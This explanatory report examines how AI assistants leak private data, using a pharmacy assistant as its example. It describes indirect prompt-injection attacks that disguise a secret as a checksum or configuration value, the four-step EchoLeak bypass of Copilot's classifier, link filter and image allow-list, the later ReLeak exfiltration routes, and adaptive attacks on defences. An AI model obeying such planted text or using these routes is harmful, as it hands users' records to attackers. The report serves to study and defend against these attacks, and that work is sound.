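The two human experiments also use different measures. Guo and colleagues report how often an individual attacker succeeded, while Nasr and colleagues report that more than 500 people collectively broke every defence they attacked. The pharmacy's situation is closer to the second, because its customers can share what they learn. One leak of the discount code may do as much damage as ten, so cutting ten leaks to one achieves little unless the company notices and changes the code. Each leak of a customer record harms a particular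 person, so one leak is much better than ten, but the company can't replace a leaked prescription the way it can replace a code.

At a pass rate of 99.99 per cent, like the one OpenAI reports for Astra, a curious customer would be unlikely to extract a secret by accident. The rate is the share of attacks that fail, so a service that few people attack would have very few leaks. But a company would find it difficult to confirm such a rate for its own assistant. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one attack in 10,000 succeeds, it would need about 30,000 independent attempts without a leak, and the result would apply only to attacks like those tested.

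## What happens when the attack arrives in a document or web page?

Suppose the pharmacy's assistant has a customer's record in its context window and opens a manufacturer's page to check whether she can take a cold remedy with her usual tablets. An attacker has added a line to the page saying that the patient's details must be registered at a certain web address before any such check. The model writes a tool call that sends her record there, then answers her question correctly, and she sees only the answer.

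Limiting her messages or closing her account wouldn't stop this indirect prompt injection, because the attacker never uses the chat. One malicious page can affect every customer whose question leads the assistant to it. But the attacker can't read the assistant's replies, so he needs the tool call to get the data out.

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2025) gives three conditions for this kind of theft: access to private data, exposure to hostile text, and a channel for sending data out. Willison calls the combination the "lethal trifecta". The pharmacy's assistant has all three: the customer's record, the manufacturer's page and the tool call. If any one is missing, the theft fails, although a hostile page could still do other damage, such as supplying a false dosage. A confidentiality instruction leaves all three in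 place and can only make the model less likely to combine them.

### The same leak in different words

In *The Framing Gap* (August 2026), Rahman and Kim tested how much such an instruction helps. An assistant had to summarise a web page. Its context window also held a made-up token and an instruction not to reveal the token to the user or send it anywhere except one trusted address. The assistant made a single decision, either to send some data to an address or to finish with a message. The tools only recorded what the assistant asked for, so nothing left the computer.

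Each trial had two runs, one with a clean page and one with a hostile page. An attack counted as successful only if the token stayed secret in the first run and leaked in the second. This design excludes leaks that would have happened without the attack.

The researchers first tried ten classes of plainly worded attack, including direct commands, hidden text, fake policies and appeals to urgency. GPT-4o did not leak the token in any of 200 trials. They then wrote seven versions that never asked the model to disclose anything. Five presented the token as a value that a routine request needed, such as a checksum (a short code for confirming that data arrived intact) or a configuration setting. The other two used an address that resembled the trusted one.

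GPT-4o leaked data in every trial of the checksum and configuration versions. The two versions with look-alike addresses caused leaks in 70 and 40 per cent of trials, another version did so in 10 per cent, and the remaining two never did. In one leak to a look-alike address, the model described its action as "Posting the page content to the trusted collector".

| Model | Plainly worded attacks | Reworded attacks |
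|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.0% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 10.0% | 62.5% |
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 19.5% | 62.5% |
| Gemma-2 (9B) | 22.0% | 86.2% |
| Mistral (7B) | 26.0% | 27.5% |

The second column slightly understates the effect of rewording because it includes a plain version of the attack, used as a baseline. On GPT-4o this version never worked, and the average for the seven reworded attacks alone is 46 per cent.

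Rewording made a large difference on every model except Mistral, but different versions worked on different models. The configuration version always succeeded on GPT-4o and never on GPT-4o mini. Presenting the token as a login field never succeeded on GPT-4o but succeeded 85 per cent of the time on GPT-4o mini.

These models are also old (GPT-4o dates from 2024), and the four open ones are small. OpenAI's own figures for GPT-6 Astra suggest that the best current models resist hostile text much better, but those tests used different attacks. Rahman and Kim recommend repeating their measurements as models change.

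### How much the instruction contributed

The researchers then varied the confidentiality instruction on GPT-4o and ran the reworded attacks again.

| Instruction | Trials | Leaks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 160 | 38.1% |
| The original instruction | 160 | 31.9% |
| A list of forbidden behaviours | 80 | 48.8% |
| The same list with the words "in any form" | 120 | 0% |

The difference between the first two rows is too small to mean much. When Rahman and Kim ran the same test twice with the original instruction, the token leaked 51 times (31.9 per cent of trials) in one run and 64 times (40.0 per cent) in the other. (The rates differ by 8 points, not the roughly 13 they report, which is the difference in the number of leaks.) One of the runs with the instruction had a higher leak rate than the run without it.

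GPT-4o also ignored all 200 plainly worded attacks when it had no confidentiality instruction, so its resistance to them probably came from its training rather than the instruction.

The researchers conclude that the model mistook the text on the hostile pages for part of its task, rather than being persuaded to break a rule. This is the confusion of instructions and data that David C describes. It fits the first two rows, but the last row shows that an instruction can still matter a great deal. The list told the model not to sign, encode, log, append or transmit the token, and it stopped every attack when it included the words "in any form". Nearly half the attacks succeeded without them.

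It is unclear why three words had this effect. Read literally, the original instruction already covered all of these attacks, because it barred the model from sending the token to any untrusted address. The researchers didn't test the phrase without the list, so the two may work only together. The numbers of trials also differ, which suggests that the conditions didn't all use the same mix of attacks. The 48.8 per cent is therefore weak evidence that a list is worse than a general instruction.

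More importantly, nobody revised the attacks after the instruction changed. Rahman and Kim tried three new versions, but these failed even against the original instruction, so they couldn't show whether the stronger instruction would stop a new attack that gets past the original. The researchers describe the broad clause as the easiest of their defences to add and the least dependable. Including it does no harm, but developers have no good reason to rely on it.

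### How many attempts an attacker needs

An attacker can try several wordings and keep the best. To estimate how much this helps, the researchers wrote five paraphrases of the checksum version and tested each ten times on GPT-4o. A paraphrase picked at random has a 52 per cent chance of working. The chance that at least one works rises to 82 per cent with two paraphrases and 96 per cent with three.

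The published figures fit a simple pattern: two paraphrases that always worked, one that worked six times in ten, and two that never worked. An attacker who tries three of them fails only if he happens to pick the three weakest, which has a chance of one in ten, and the middling one then fails as well:

Chance of failure with three wordings = 1/10 × 4/10 = 4%

The curve is steep because the researchers were paraphrasing one of their two strongest attacks. Five paraphrases of the other, the configuration version, succeeded only 14 per cent of the time on average. The best succeeded 70 per cent of the time, so the other four must have failed every time. An attacker who tried three of the five, chosen at random, would have a 42 per cent chance of success.

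Inventing an attack was harder still. The researchers wrote 13 pages that each gave a new reason for including the token, and all of them failed in 130 trials. But when they put four of the unsuccessful labels for the token into the checksum page, which already worked, the token leaked in 10 of 40 trials. The difficult part is therefore finding the first page that works, after which anyone who sees it can copy it and change the details.

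GPT-4o never revealed the token when the label identified it as a credential, even on that page. Rahman and Kim suspect that such words make the model more cautious than the developer's instruction does. This can't be true of all models, since GPT-4o mini usually revealed the token when the page described it as a login field. Even on GPT-4o, this caution would do little to protect the pharmacy, because an attacker chooses the words on his page and can avoid such labels.

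### The test on ChatGPT

The same attacks failed on ChatGPT. Using their own account, Rahman and Kim gave the assistant a made-up secret during a conversation and asked it to summarise hostile web pages they had put online. It leaked the secret in none of 48 valid trials, although some of these pages had worked every time on GPT-4o through OpenAI's developer interface. With so few trials, the true leak rate could still be as high as 7.4 per cent.

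The researchers couldn't tell what had protected the secret. ChatGPT may have been running a different model, filtering the pages, or following a stricter system prompt. The test was also easier to pass than the laboratory version because the assistant had no connected service through which to send the secret. The test checked only whether the secret appeared in the reply, which in a real attack goes to the user rather than the attacker.

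Researchers at the security firm Check Point have since stolen data from ChatGPT by another route, according to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*. ChatGPT runs each user's code in a separate container, but containers for different accounts could read and write notes in the same internal service. Check Point left instructions there and used a prompt or shared conversation to make the victim's assistant look for them. While answering an ordinary question, the assistant fetched email from the victim's connected Gmail account and passed it to the attacker's session. OpenAI has closed this route. The attack needed a connected account and a way to send data out, and the 48 trials tested neither.

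### Checks that don't depend on the assistant

Rahman and Kim also tested protections outside the assistant's own judgement. First, they asked GPT-4o mini to read each page and decide whether it contained instructions to disclose a secret. It flagged all 80 hostile pages and none of the clean ones, even though the same model leaked the token in most trials while summarising. This is a best case, because the prompt described exactly what to look for.

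Next they wrote a program that searched outgoing data for the token. The hostile pages called for the token in six forms, five of them disguised. The program stopped only the undisguised copies, and the overall leak rate fell from 56.7 to 50.0 per cent. The researchers then extended the program to decode those five disguises, and it stopped all of them. But tokens disguised with a simple letter-substitution cipher, which the researchers had kept back for testing, got through every time.

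A destination allow-list avoids this problem because it doesn't examine the data. The software compares the address in each tool call with a list of approved addresses and refuses any other. The leak rate was necessarily 0 per cent, because the test defined a leak as the token going to an unapproved address. The result is still useful, because an attacker who rewords the page or disguises the token still needs it sent to an address he can read from.

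How much the restriction interferes with the assistant's work depends on what the assistant does. If the pharmacy's assistant only sends data to the company's order system, the list has one entry and nobody will notice the restriction. If it also has to open any manufacturer's website, a complete list is impractical. Opening a page can also send data, because the address can contain text, so the company would have to restrict which pages the assistant opens as well as where it sends data.

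The other successful defence splits the assistant into two parts. A planner receives the user's request and the secret and writes the tool calls, but is never given the web page. A reader receives the page and summarises it, but has neither the secret nor any tools. Hostile text in the page can make the summary wrong, but it can't reach the secret or the tools that could send it.

The researchers tested the split on Llama-3.1 (8B), where the reworded attacks leaked the token in 21.2 per cent of trials without a defence. With the split, the token leaked in none of 80 trials. (For plainly worded attacks, the paper reports no leaks in 100 trials in one place and one in 100 in another.) When the page was put in a separate input channel instead, the rate was 38.8 per cent, and with SecAlign, the training method that Nasr and colleagues also broke, it was 32.5 per cent. SecAlign stopped a standard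 injection in all 20 trials, so it was working as intended. It trains the model to ignore commands in outside text, and it failed when the text resembled part of the job.

With the split in place, nine of ten summaries still named the main things on the page. This result probably understates how much the split limits the assistant, because summarising a page needs no further decisions. If the dose on the manufacturer's page depended on the patient's age, the planner couldn't read this and go back to the record to check the age. The company would have to anticipate such steps or let some information pass from the reader to the planner, which would give hostile text a way to reach the planner.

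The laboratory test was too simple to establish how these defences would perform in a real assistant. The token had no legitimate use, whereas the pharmacy's assistant must send parts of a record to some systems and not others. The assistant in the test also acted only once, so the researchers couldn't see whether it would try another way after the software refused a call, or send the token in pieces.

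### When the attacks adapt

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences in assistants that complete longer tasks, such as paying bills or booking travel. Nasr and colleagues had already shown that attackers with large resources could break published defences. The attacker in *AutoDojo* has far fewer resources. He doesn't know which defence the assistant uses and can't see how the model works. He can only plant text somewhere the assistant will read, such as a hotel review, and count how often it has the effect he wants.

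The attack runs in a loop, like those of Nasr and colleagues, and starts from a few known injections. In each round, a language model (Gemini 3.1 Pro in the main tests) generates a possible explanation for why earlier attempts failed, then writes a new injection. The software scores that injection across several user requests. After six rounds, the attacker keeps the best of the new injections.

The table compares this with a fixed, hand-written attack on GPT-4o mini. The figures are the share of cases in which the assistant carried out the attacker's instruction, which could call for any unwanted action, not just a leak.

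| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Filters incoming text | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | Filters incoming text | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | Filters incoming text | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | Limits actions to the user's request | 2.6% | 6.4% |

PIGuard had a perfect score against the fixed attack, but an adaptive attack with six rounds of revision got past it in more than a quarter of cases. This is a reason to doubt that GPT-4o mini's perfect score as a detector would hold against an attacker who was trying to get past it. The choice of model matters too. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, a more resistant model, the adaptive attack raised PIGuard's failure rate only to 4.6 per cent. A resistant model can also make a weak defence look good, because there are few successful attacks left to prevent. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attack succeeded in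 only 0.3 per cent of cases with no defence.

The filters also interfered with ordinary work. When there was no attack, PIGuard and ProtectAI cut the share of tasks that the assistants completed by a quarter to a half, because they removed harmless text that the assistants needed. DRIFT reduced the share by 18 percentage points on GPT-4o mini and 25 on Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL, the full system on which Rahman and Kim based their planner and reader, gave the best protection overall but reduced the share most on four of the five models. Progent and ROPE, which also restrict actions, reduced it less, by at most 7 points. Ma and colleagues partly designed ROPE themselves.

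Ma and colleagues found that requests were most dangerous when they left the action to outside content, such as a request to do everything on an online to-do list. With PIGuard protecting GPT-4o mini, the adaptive attack succeeded in 17.3 per cent of cases when the user fully specified the action and 54.2 per cent when the user left it open. In an open task, a hostile entry doesn't need to look like a command because the user has already asked the assistant to act on the entries it finds. A customer who asks the pharmacy's assistant to follow the steps in a recall notice creates the same risk.

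DRIFT, Progent and ROPE didn't show this weakness, and attacks on them succeeded in at most 11 per cent of cases for any type of request. For many open tasks, DRIFT and Progent let the assistant read but not change anything. This restriction makes the attack harder but also prevents the assistant from doing some of what the user asked.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, can search an employee's email and files to answer questions. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal that data by sending the employee one email (SiliconANGLE, 2025). They named the flaw EchoLeak. The attack was zero-click, meaning the victim didn't have to click on anything.

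Microsoft had several safeguards against such an attack. In *EchoLeak* (2025), Reddy and Gujral explain how the researchers got past each of them:

1. A classifier screened incoming text for injected instructions. The email looked harmless and its instructions were subtle, so it passed.
2. Copilot removed outside links from its replies. The filter recognised the usual way of writing a link but missed a less common one.
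3. The victim would still have had to click the link. The researchers used an image instead, since browsers fetch images automatically.
4. The browser loaded images only from approved sites. One of these, a Microsoft Teams domain, could fetch an image from elsewhere, so the request reached the attacker's server through an approved address.

The last step shows how a destination allow-list can fail outside the laboratory. Microsoft had restricted images in Bing Chat in much the same way in 2023. Such a list protects data only if no approved site forwards requests elsewhere, and a large company may not know whether any of its own services do. In Rahman and Kim's experiment, the trusted address couldn't forward anything.

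EchoLeak is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public register of software flaws and has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, according to Information Security Buzz, and Aim published the details in June. Microsoft said nobody had used the flaw in a real attack, as reported in SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

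### The same product in 2026

The fix closed that particular route. In December 2026 the same research team, now part of Cato Networks, disclosed three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, called ReLeak (Simonovich, 2026). Each again began with an email. According to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, Copilot didn't obey direct commands in the email but followed instructions that looked like legitimate requests. GPT-4o behaved in much the same way in the laboratory.

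Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes three attacks that each sent data out in a different way. In the first, Copilot put confidential data in the address of an image, and Microsoft's search engine Bing carried the data to the attacker's server when it fetched the image. In the second, Copilot created an office document containing such an address, and Microsoft's background software sent the data when it opened the document. In the third, Copilot ran code that sent the data directly, even though the environment for running code was supposed to have no outside connection.

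The researchers reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, and Microsoft fixed them between 17 September and 15 November. Microsoft has publicly confirmed the third, CVE-2026-78501, and rated its severity 8.6 out of 10. When Cato published its report, the public records for the other two were still blank. Cato, which sells protection for AI systems, knew of no customers who had lost data.

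Criminals have started to plant instructions in email too. In October 2026 the security company Barracuda described phishing messages with hidden text for the recipient's AI assistant (Infosecurity Magazine, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*). The text could make the assistant describe the message as genuine or urgent in its summary, so that the recipient would open it. The theft still depended on a person opening an attachment or following a link. Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was.

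## Why do assistants repeat private material that nobody asked for?

An assistant can reveal private information without being attacked. For example, a customer's daughter might ask when the pharmacy closes, and the assistant might mention her mother's antidepressants in its reply. This can happen because language models have components that copy text from earlier in the context window, and these can operate even when the task doesn't call for copying. The model can also misjudge the task and mention the prescription because that seems helpful.

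In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) found signs of both faults in reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They labelled 100 cases of private data in the reasoning and 100 in the answers by hand, according to apparent cause. In the reasoning, about 91 per cent of the labels were for simple recollection, where the model wrote down one or more private values. In the answers, the most common label was a misunderstanding of the situation (40 per cent). Other answers treated some details as less sensitive than others (16 per cent) or treated whoever was asking as trustworthy (11 per cent). The labels describe how the text reads, and the researchers didn't trace the leaks to particular components.

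### How a model copies text

The best-understood copying component is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and makes the model more likely to output whatever followed it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) explains how it works with a second head in an earlier layer. Suppose the pharmacy's system prompt contains "discount code 418207", which the model reads as the tokens "discount", "code", "418" and "207". In its reply, the assistant has just written "discount code".

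1. The head in the earlier layer has already added to each token's hidden state some information about the token before it. The hidden state of "418" therefore records that "code" came just before.
2. At the end of the reply so far, the induction head computes a query that matches tokens preceded by "code". The best match is "418".
3. The head gives "418" most of its attention and makes it more likely to be the next token.
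4. If the model writes "418", the same calculation then finds the token that followed "418" and promotes "207".

Olsson and colleagues write this rule as [A][B] … [A] → [B], where A and B can be any tokens. They identify induction heads by testing attention heads on repeated sequences of random tokens. During the repeat, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current token the first time and makes the model more likely to predict it.

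The rule also applies regardless of why the words "discount code" appear in the reply. A refusal to share the discount code contains them, so in principle an induction head could promote "418" there too. The model usually writes something else because other components also influence the next token, and some attention heads specifically weaken copying.

Olsson and colleagues removed induction heads from small, simple transformers and showed that much of the models' ability to learn from earlier text depends on these heads. Their evidence for large models was mostly correlational.

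### Copying the meaning instead of the words

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a second kind of induction head, which copies whole words or names instead of single tokens. To find these heads, they took a head's output from a prompt where a multi-token name had appeared earlier, inserted it into a prompt where the name hadn't appeared, and measured how much more likely the name's second token became. A head that copies only the next token would have little effect on the second token's probability, but some heads raised it substantially.

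The researchers then disabled each kind of head in turn. Without the token-copying heads, Llama-2 (7B) could no longer copy nonsense, but it could still translate words and give synonyms. Without the heads that copy meaning, it got worse at translation and synonyms but could still copy nonsense. In both cases it could still copy ordinary English words, because either kind of head is enough for that. When the researchers disabled 32 token-copying heads and prompted the model to copy a sentence, it paraphrased the sentence instead.

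The second route also works across languages. The researchers recorded the output of the meaning-copying heads while the model translated a Spanish word into Italian, then inserted it while the model translated a Japanese word into Chinese. The model tended to produce the Chinese translation of the Spanish word.

A random discount code can probably leak only if the assistant copies its tokens, since the digits have no meaning. A note that the customer takes an antidepressant can leak through its tokens or its meaning, so the assistant may repeat it in different words or in the daughter's language.

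Feucht and colleagues tested four models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the separation was less clear in one of them, Pythia. All the tasks called for copying or translation, so the results show how a model copies but not why it would start copying when nobody asked it to.

### Why developers can't just remove copying

The pharmacy's assistant needs to copy text to repeat an order number, quote a leaflet or spell a customer's name correctly. Godey and Artzi (2026) calculated in *Copy-Paste Language Models* that about 60 per cent of the tokens in a popular collection of training text had appeared earlier in the same stretch of about 4,000 tokens. A model that couldn't copy would predict such text badly.

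Godey and Artzi did the opposite and gave models an extra component for copying. After further training, their 1.7-billion-parameter models scored 1.2 to 5.1 points higher on average in tests of maths, programming and following instructions. In a test of finding a seven-digit number hidden in irrelevant text, the component raised one design's score from 14.3 to 99.4 per cent. Without it, that design could look back only 256 tokens at a time. The assistant needs the same skill to recognise an employee's discount code.

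Copying explains only part of these gains, because the models also became better at predicting tokens they didn't copy. The researchers think the component helped mainly by improving how the rest of the model learned. But the results give developers little reason to think they could remove copying without making an assistant worse.

### Models that repeat the prompt

In the simplest kind of unrequested copying, a model answers a message by repeating it. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Okulska, Naskręcki and colleagues, 2026) studied this in six small models. Such replies are rare, so the researchers first had to collect prompts likely to produce them. They had each model write short texts, such as explanations and pieces of code, and then gave each text back to the same model as a prompt ten times. They kept a text if at least one reply repeated at least 40 per cent of it in one unbroken stretch.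 They collected 64 texts from each model, 384 in total.

A second set of 384 test prompts came from giving each model a simple request and using its reply as the next prompt, for ten rounds. The final replies became the test prompts. Many of them sounded like an assistant talking, so a model that received one had no question to answer.

Okulska and colleagues then ran both sets on all six models and on compressed versions of three of them. They counted a reply as an echo if it began with at least the first 40 per cent of the prompt. Rates ranged from zero to 15.36 per cent. The highest came from a compressed version of SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, set to always choose the most likely token. Echoing was usually more common at this setting than at more random ones, so random sampling isn't the only cause.

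The researchers also checked whether the models were repeating memorised training data. For the OLMo models, the first five words of the prompt appeared in the training data they searched for 32.6 per cent of echoed prompts and 9.4 per cent of prompts that produced no echo. For SmolLM2, the figures were 26.3 and 18.0 per cent. Memorisation may therefore contribute, but most echoed prompts had no such match.

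Two further experiments suggested that copying heads were involved. In the first, Okulska and colleagues took 128 prompts that had produced no echoes and forced each reply to begin with the first few tokens of the prompt. In the second, they returned to the echo-prone prompts and disabled either the eight heads that scored highest on a test for induction heads or 16 heads chosen at random.

| Model | Echo rate, 2 tokens forced | 5 tokens forced | Echo-prone prompts, all heads working | 8 copying heads disabled | 16 random heads disabled |
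|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3n (E4B) | 16.1% | 39.9% | 4.97% | 0.01% | 4.65% |
| Qwen3.5 (4B) | 12.7% | 39.8% | 0.07% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| SmolLM2 (1.7B) | 11.7% | 26.1% | 1.97% | 0.07% | 1.47% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 5.4% | 20.2% | 0.62% | 0.05% | 0.28% |
| OLMo-2 (13B) | 1.8% | 7.9% | 0.35% | 0.04% | 0.35% |
| OLMo-2 (1B) | 1.7% | 7.7% | 0.71% | 0.01% | 0.56% |

Qwen3.5 almost never echoed a prompt on its own, but it often continued the copy when its reply was forced to begin with the prompt's first five tokens. Starting the copy therefore seems to be the rare step. An attacker might exploit this by getting a model to begin its reply with the opening words of the protected text. Forcing five tokens may also have made the test easier to meet, since repeating only ten tokens of a 24-token prompt counts as an echo.

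Disabling the copying heads nearly eliminated echoes on every model, which is good evidence that these heads help cause the echoes. Disabling twice as many random heads made little difference on Gemma 3n but more than halved the echo rate on Llama 3.2, so part of the effect on Llama may come from damaging the model in any way. The experiment counted only echoes, so it doesn't show what other abilities the models lost.

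These figures don't estimate how often a deployed assistant repeats its context, because the models are small and the researchers looked for prompts that cause echoing. The models repeated the user's own message, so no secret leaked. The same heads could copy from a system prompt or customer record, since it is in the same sequence of tokens, but the study didn't test this.

### Whether a disclosure suits the situation

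Copying heads may explain how a prescription gets from the record into the reply, but not why the model included it in an answer about opening hours. To judge whether a disclosure is proper, researchers often use contextual integrity, a theory that Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. It distinguishes privacy from secrecy and holds that a disclosure is proper if it follows the norms of the setting. Those norms depend on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and the terms on which it is shared.

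The assistant can properly discuss the mother's prescription with her, and probably with her doctor. It shouldn't mention the prescription to a daughter who asks when the pharmacy closes, but it might discuss collection with the same daughter if her mother has authorised her to pick up the medicine. An instruction never to reveal the contents of a record gets some of these cases wrong, and so does an instruction to be as helpful as possible.

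Assistants with a memory make this harder because they carry information from one setting to another. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) points out that someone may share medical information to get health advice, and agree to have the assistant remember it, without wanting it to appear elsewhere. In *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), people who had told assistants about a disability found it acceptable for the assistant to bring it up if it was relevant to the current task, and more acceptable if the assistant explained where the information came from.

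ConfAIde, an early test of such judgements, found that GPT-4 revealed private information inappropriately 39 per cent of the time, according to *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025). Another test, PrivacyLens, turned descriptions of sensitive situations into tasks for an assistant. *IDP-Bench* (2026) reports that leading models of the time leaked private information in more than 25 per cent of these interactions, and often behaved differently when carrying out a task than when answering a direct question about it. Asking an assistant whether it would share a prescription is therefore a poor way to predict whether it will share one during a task.

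### A memory full of private details

Most early tests gave the model only one or two pieces of information. For *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah and colleagues invented ten people with an average of 147 personal details each, about topics such as health, money, housing and relationships. They paired each person with about 46 tasks, such as applying for a loan or negotiating a lease. The model received all the person's details as memories and wrote a message to the recipient named in the task.

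A detail could be necessary for one task and inappropriate for another, so GPT-5 labelled the details separately for each task. It judged them from the viewpoints of three kinds of people, ranging from very protective of their privacy to unconcerned, and a label counted only if all three viewpoints agreed. This left an average of about 7 necessary details and 84 inappropriate ones per task. DeepSeek-R1 then read the messages and listed the details they revealed.

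The main measure is the share of a person's details that the model revealed at least once when it should have withheld them, across five replies to each task. The second measure, completeness, is the average share of the necessary details that the model included, so a model that reveals nothing can't do well on both.

| Model | Details revealed improperly at least once | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
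| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 44.4% | 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Mistral (7B) | 56.9% | 46.6% |
| Qwen-3 (32B) | 69.1% | 57.6% |

The 69.1 per cent for Qwen-3 is closer to a worst case than to the share of its messages that contained a leak, since each detail had many opportunities to appear in the wrong message. With one reply per task, GPT-5 had improperly revealed 0.1 per cent of the details after the first task and 9.6 per cent after 40. That is about 14 of 147 details, or a new one every three messages on average. With five replies per task, the figure rose to 25.1 per cent, because the model leaked different details each time it received the same prompt. A company that checked only one reply to each task would have missed more than half of the leaked details.

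GPT-4o leaked least but also left out the most necessary information. GPT-5 did better than o3, Llama, Gemini and Mistral on both measures, so a model can leak less without leaving out more. GPT-5 may have had an advantage because it also wrote the labels.

The models often recognised which subject was relevant but not how much detail to share. In messages to a university's financial aid office, GPT-5 included 81.7 per cent of the necessary financial details but also revealed 14.3 per cent of the unnecessary ones at least once. Other leaks came from unrelated subjects. One message to a company's benefits department included the case number of the user's divorce, and another mentioned a withheld bonus to a hospital emergency department. Adding more irrelevant details to the memory made GPT-5 leak more but no better at including the necessary ones.

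The test probably misses some leaks, because DeepSeek-R1 counted a detail only if the message stated it in full, and readers can also infer facts that a message doesn't state. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) also criticises the test because many of the memories make sense only together and much of the published data has no labels, which makes the results hard to reproduce. Some labels may be missing on purpose, since the three viewpoints disagreed, or GPT-5 was unsure, on more than a third of the details in an average task.

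The published table covers models from 2025 or earlier. The closest newer figures for leading commercial models are OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on difficult office tasks, but those tasks are too different from *CIMemories* to compare directly. *PiSAs* (2026) tested systems in which several people share a group of assistants. None of the arrangements tested gave acceptable privacy, even though all the users were cooperative. Dividing the information mostly moved the improper disclosures to other parts of the system.

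### Asking the model to be discreet

A developer might first try to prevent over-sharing by telling the model to include only what the task needs. Mireshghallah and colleagues tested two such prompts on GPT-5. The milder one told the model to leave out unnecessary or private information, and the stricter one told it to put privacy first and include the absolute minimum. Both prompts reduced improper disclosures, but they also made the model leave out more of the necessary details. A third prompt, which stressed that the message must include everything necessary, increased both improper disclosures and necessary details. The prompts changed how much the model shared more than how well it selected what to share. At the pharmacy, a strict prompt might keep the antidepressants out of the reply to the daughter, but also make the assistant less useful when her mother asks about them.

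A more specific rule can sometimes help. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, 2026) reports tests of several newer open models in a setting much like the pharmacy's. The system prompt contained invented records for three people, one of whom was the user, and an instruction to disclose personal data only to the person it concerned. In one test, the user stated a wrong value for someone else's record and asked the assistant to correct it if necessary. Apertus (70B), a Swiss model released in 2026, revealed protected data in 95 per cent of these cases, compared with 4 per cent when the user asked for the data directly. It seems to have treated the request as checking an entry. A smaller version of Apertus declined to confirm or correct a number, then gave the right one in the next sentence.

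Otroshi Shahreza then added a rule against confirming, correcting or completing other people's details. The leak rate fell from 66 to 21 per cent on Qwen3 (32B), but only to 88 per cent on Apertus (70B). Gemma 4 (31B) had no leaks with either rule. The choice of model therefore mattered more than the extra rule, although the rule helped on some models.

Training may improve a model's judgement more than prompts do. *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reproduces the summary of a study that trained models to reason about which disclosures suit a situation. Training on only about 700 invented examples substantially reduced improper disclosures without making the models less useful, and the improvement carried over to the PrivacyLens test. *It Takes Two* (2026) found that on the harder *CIMemories* test, this method lowered Qwen3 (4B)'s rate of improper disclosure only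 from about 26 to 21 per cent after 48 tasks. The paper's own training method kept the rate below 5 per cent.

That starting rate of 26 per cent is much lower than the 69 per cent that Mireshghallah and colleagues measured on a far larger Qwen model. The two set-ups presumably differed, so the 5 per cent probably isn't comparable with the figures in the table above. Training can also make a model's judgement worse. According to *Privacy Collapse* (2026), further training for helpfulness can lead a model to volunteer details from its memory, such as by mentioning an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

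### Private data in the reasoning

A reasoning model can keep a secret out of its answer but still write it in the reasoning that comes first. Whether this matters depends on who can read the reasoning. Some products show it to the user, and a company may store it in its logs even when the user never sees it.

Green and colleagues gave models an invented person's profile and a situation, such as booking a restaurant table, and asked for one item from the profile. The prompt told the models to replace private values in their reasoning with placeholders. Seven of the eight reasoning models used a placeholder in about 1 per cent of cases or fewer, and the eighth, DeepSeek-R1, did so in 5.4 per cent. Depending on the model, 19 to 78 per cent of the reasoning texts contained private data. The researchers compare this to being told not to think of a pink elephant. Naming a forbidden subject can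 also affect replies that never mention it.

Private data in the reasoning can also reach the answer. On average, 5.6 per cent of the answers contained some reasoning, and for one model, s1, the rate was 26.4 per cent. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 refused to give the user's age, then started reasoning again within its answer and stated the age. Attackers can also ask for the reasoning. In about a quarter of cases, a simple request to extract the reasoning revealed at least one private detail that a similar request for the system prompt did not.

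To see whether models need the data, the researchers stopped each model after its reasoning, used software to replace the private values with placeholders, and then let the model answer. The share of cases without an improper disclosure rose by about 3 percentage points on average, but the share of permitted information that the models provided fell by about 8 points. So most of the models were making some use of the values they had copied.

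Longer reasoning had mixed effects. When Green and colleagues increased three models' reasoning from 175 to 1,050 tokens, the rate of improper disclosures in the answers fell by about 10 percentage points, but the rate of private data appearing in the reasoning rose by about 12 points. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) found a similar pattern in assistants that can piece together a sensitive conclusion from several sources. Turning on reasoning lowered the leak rate in final answers from 89.4 to 81.4 per cent, but some of the reasoning revealed the conclusion even when the answer didn't.

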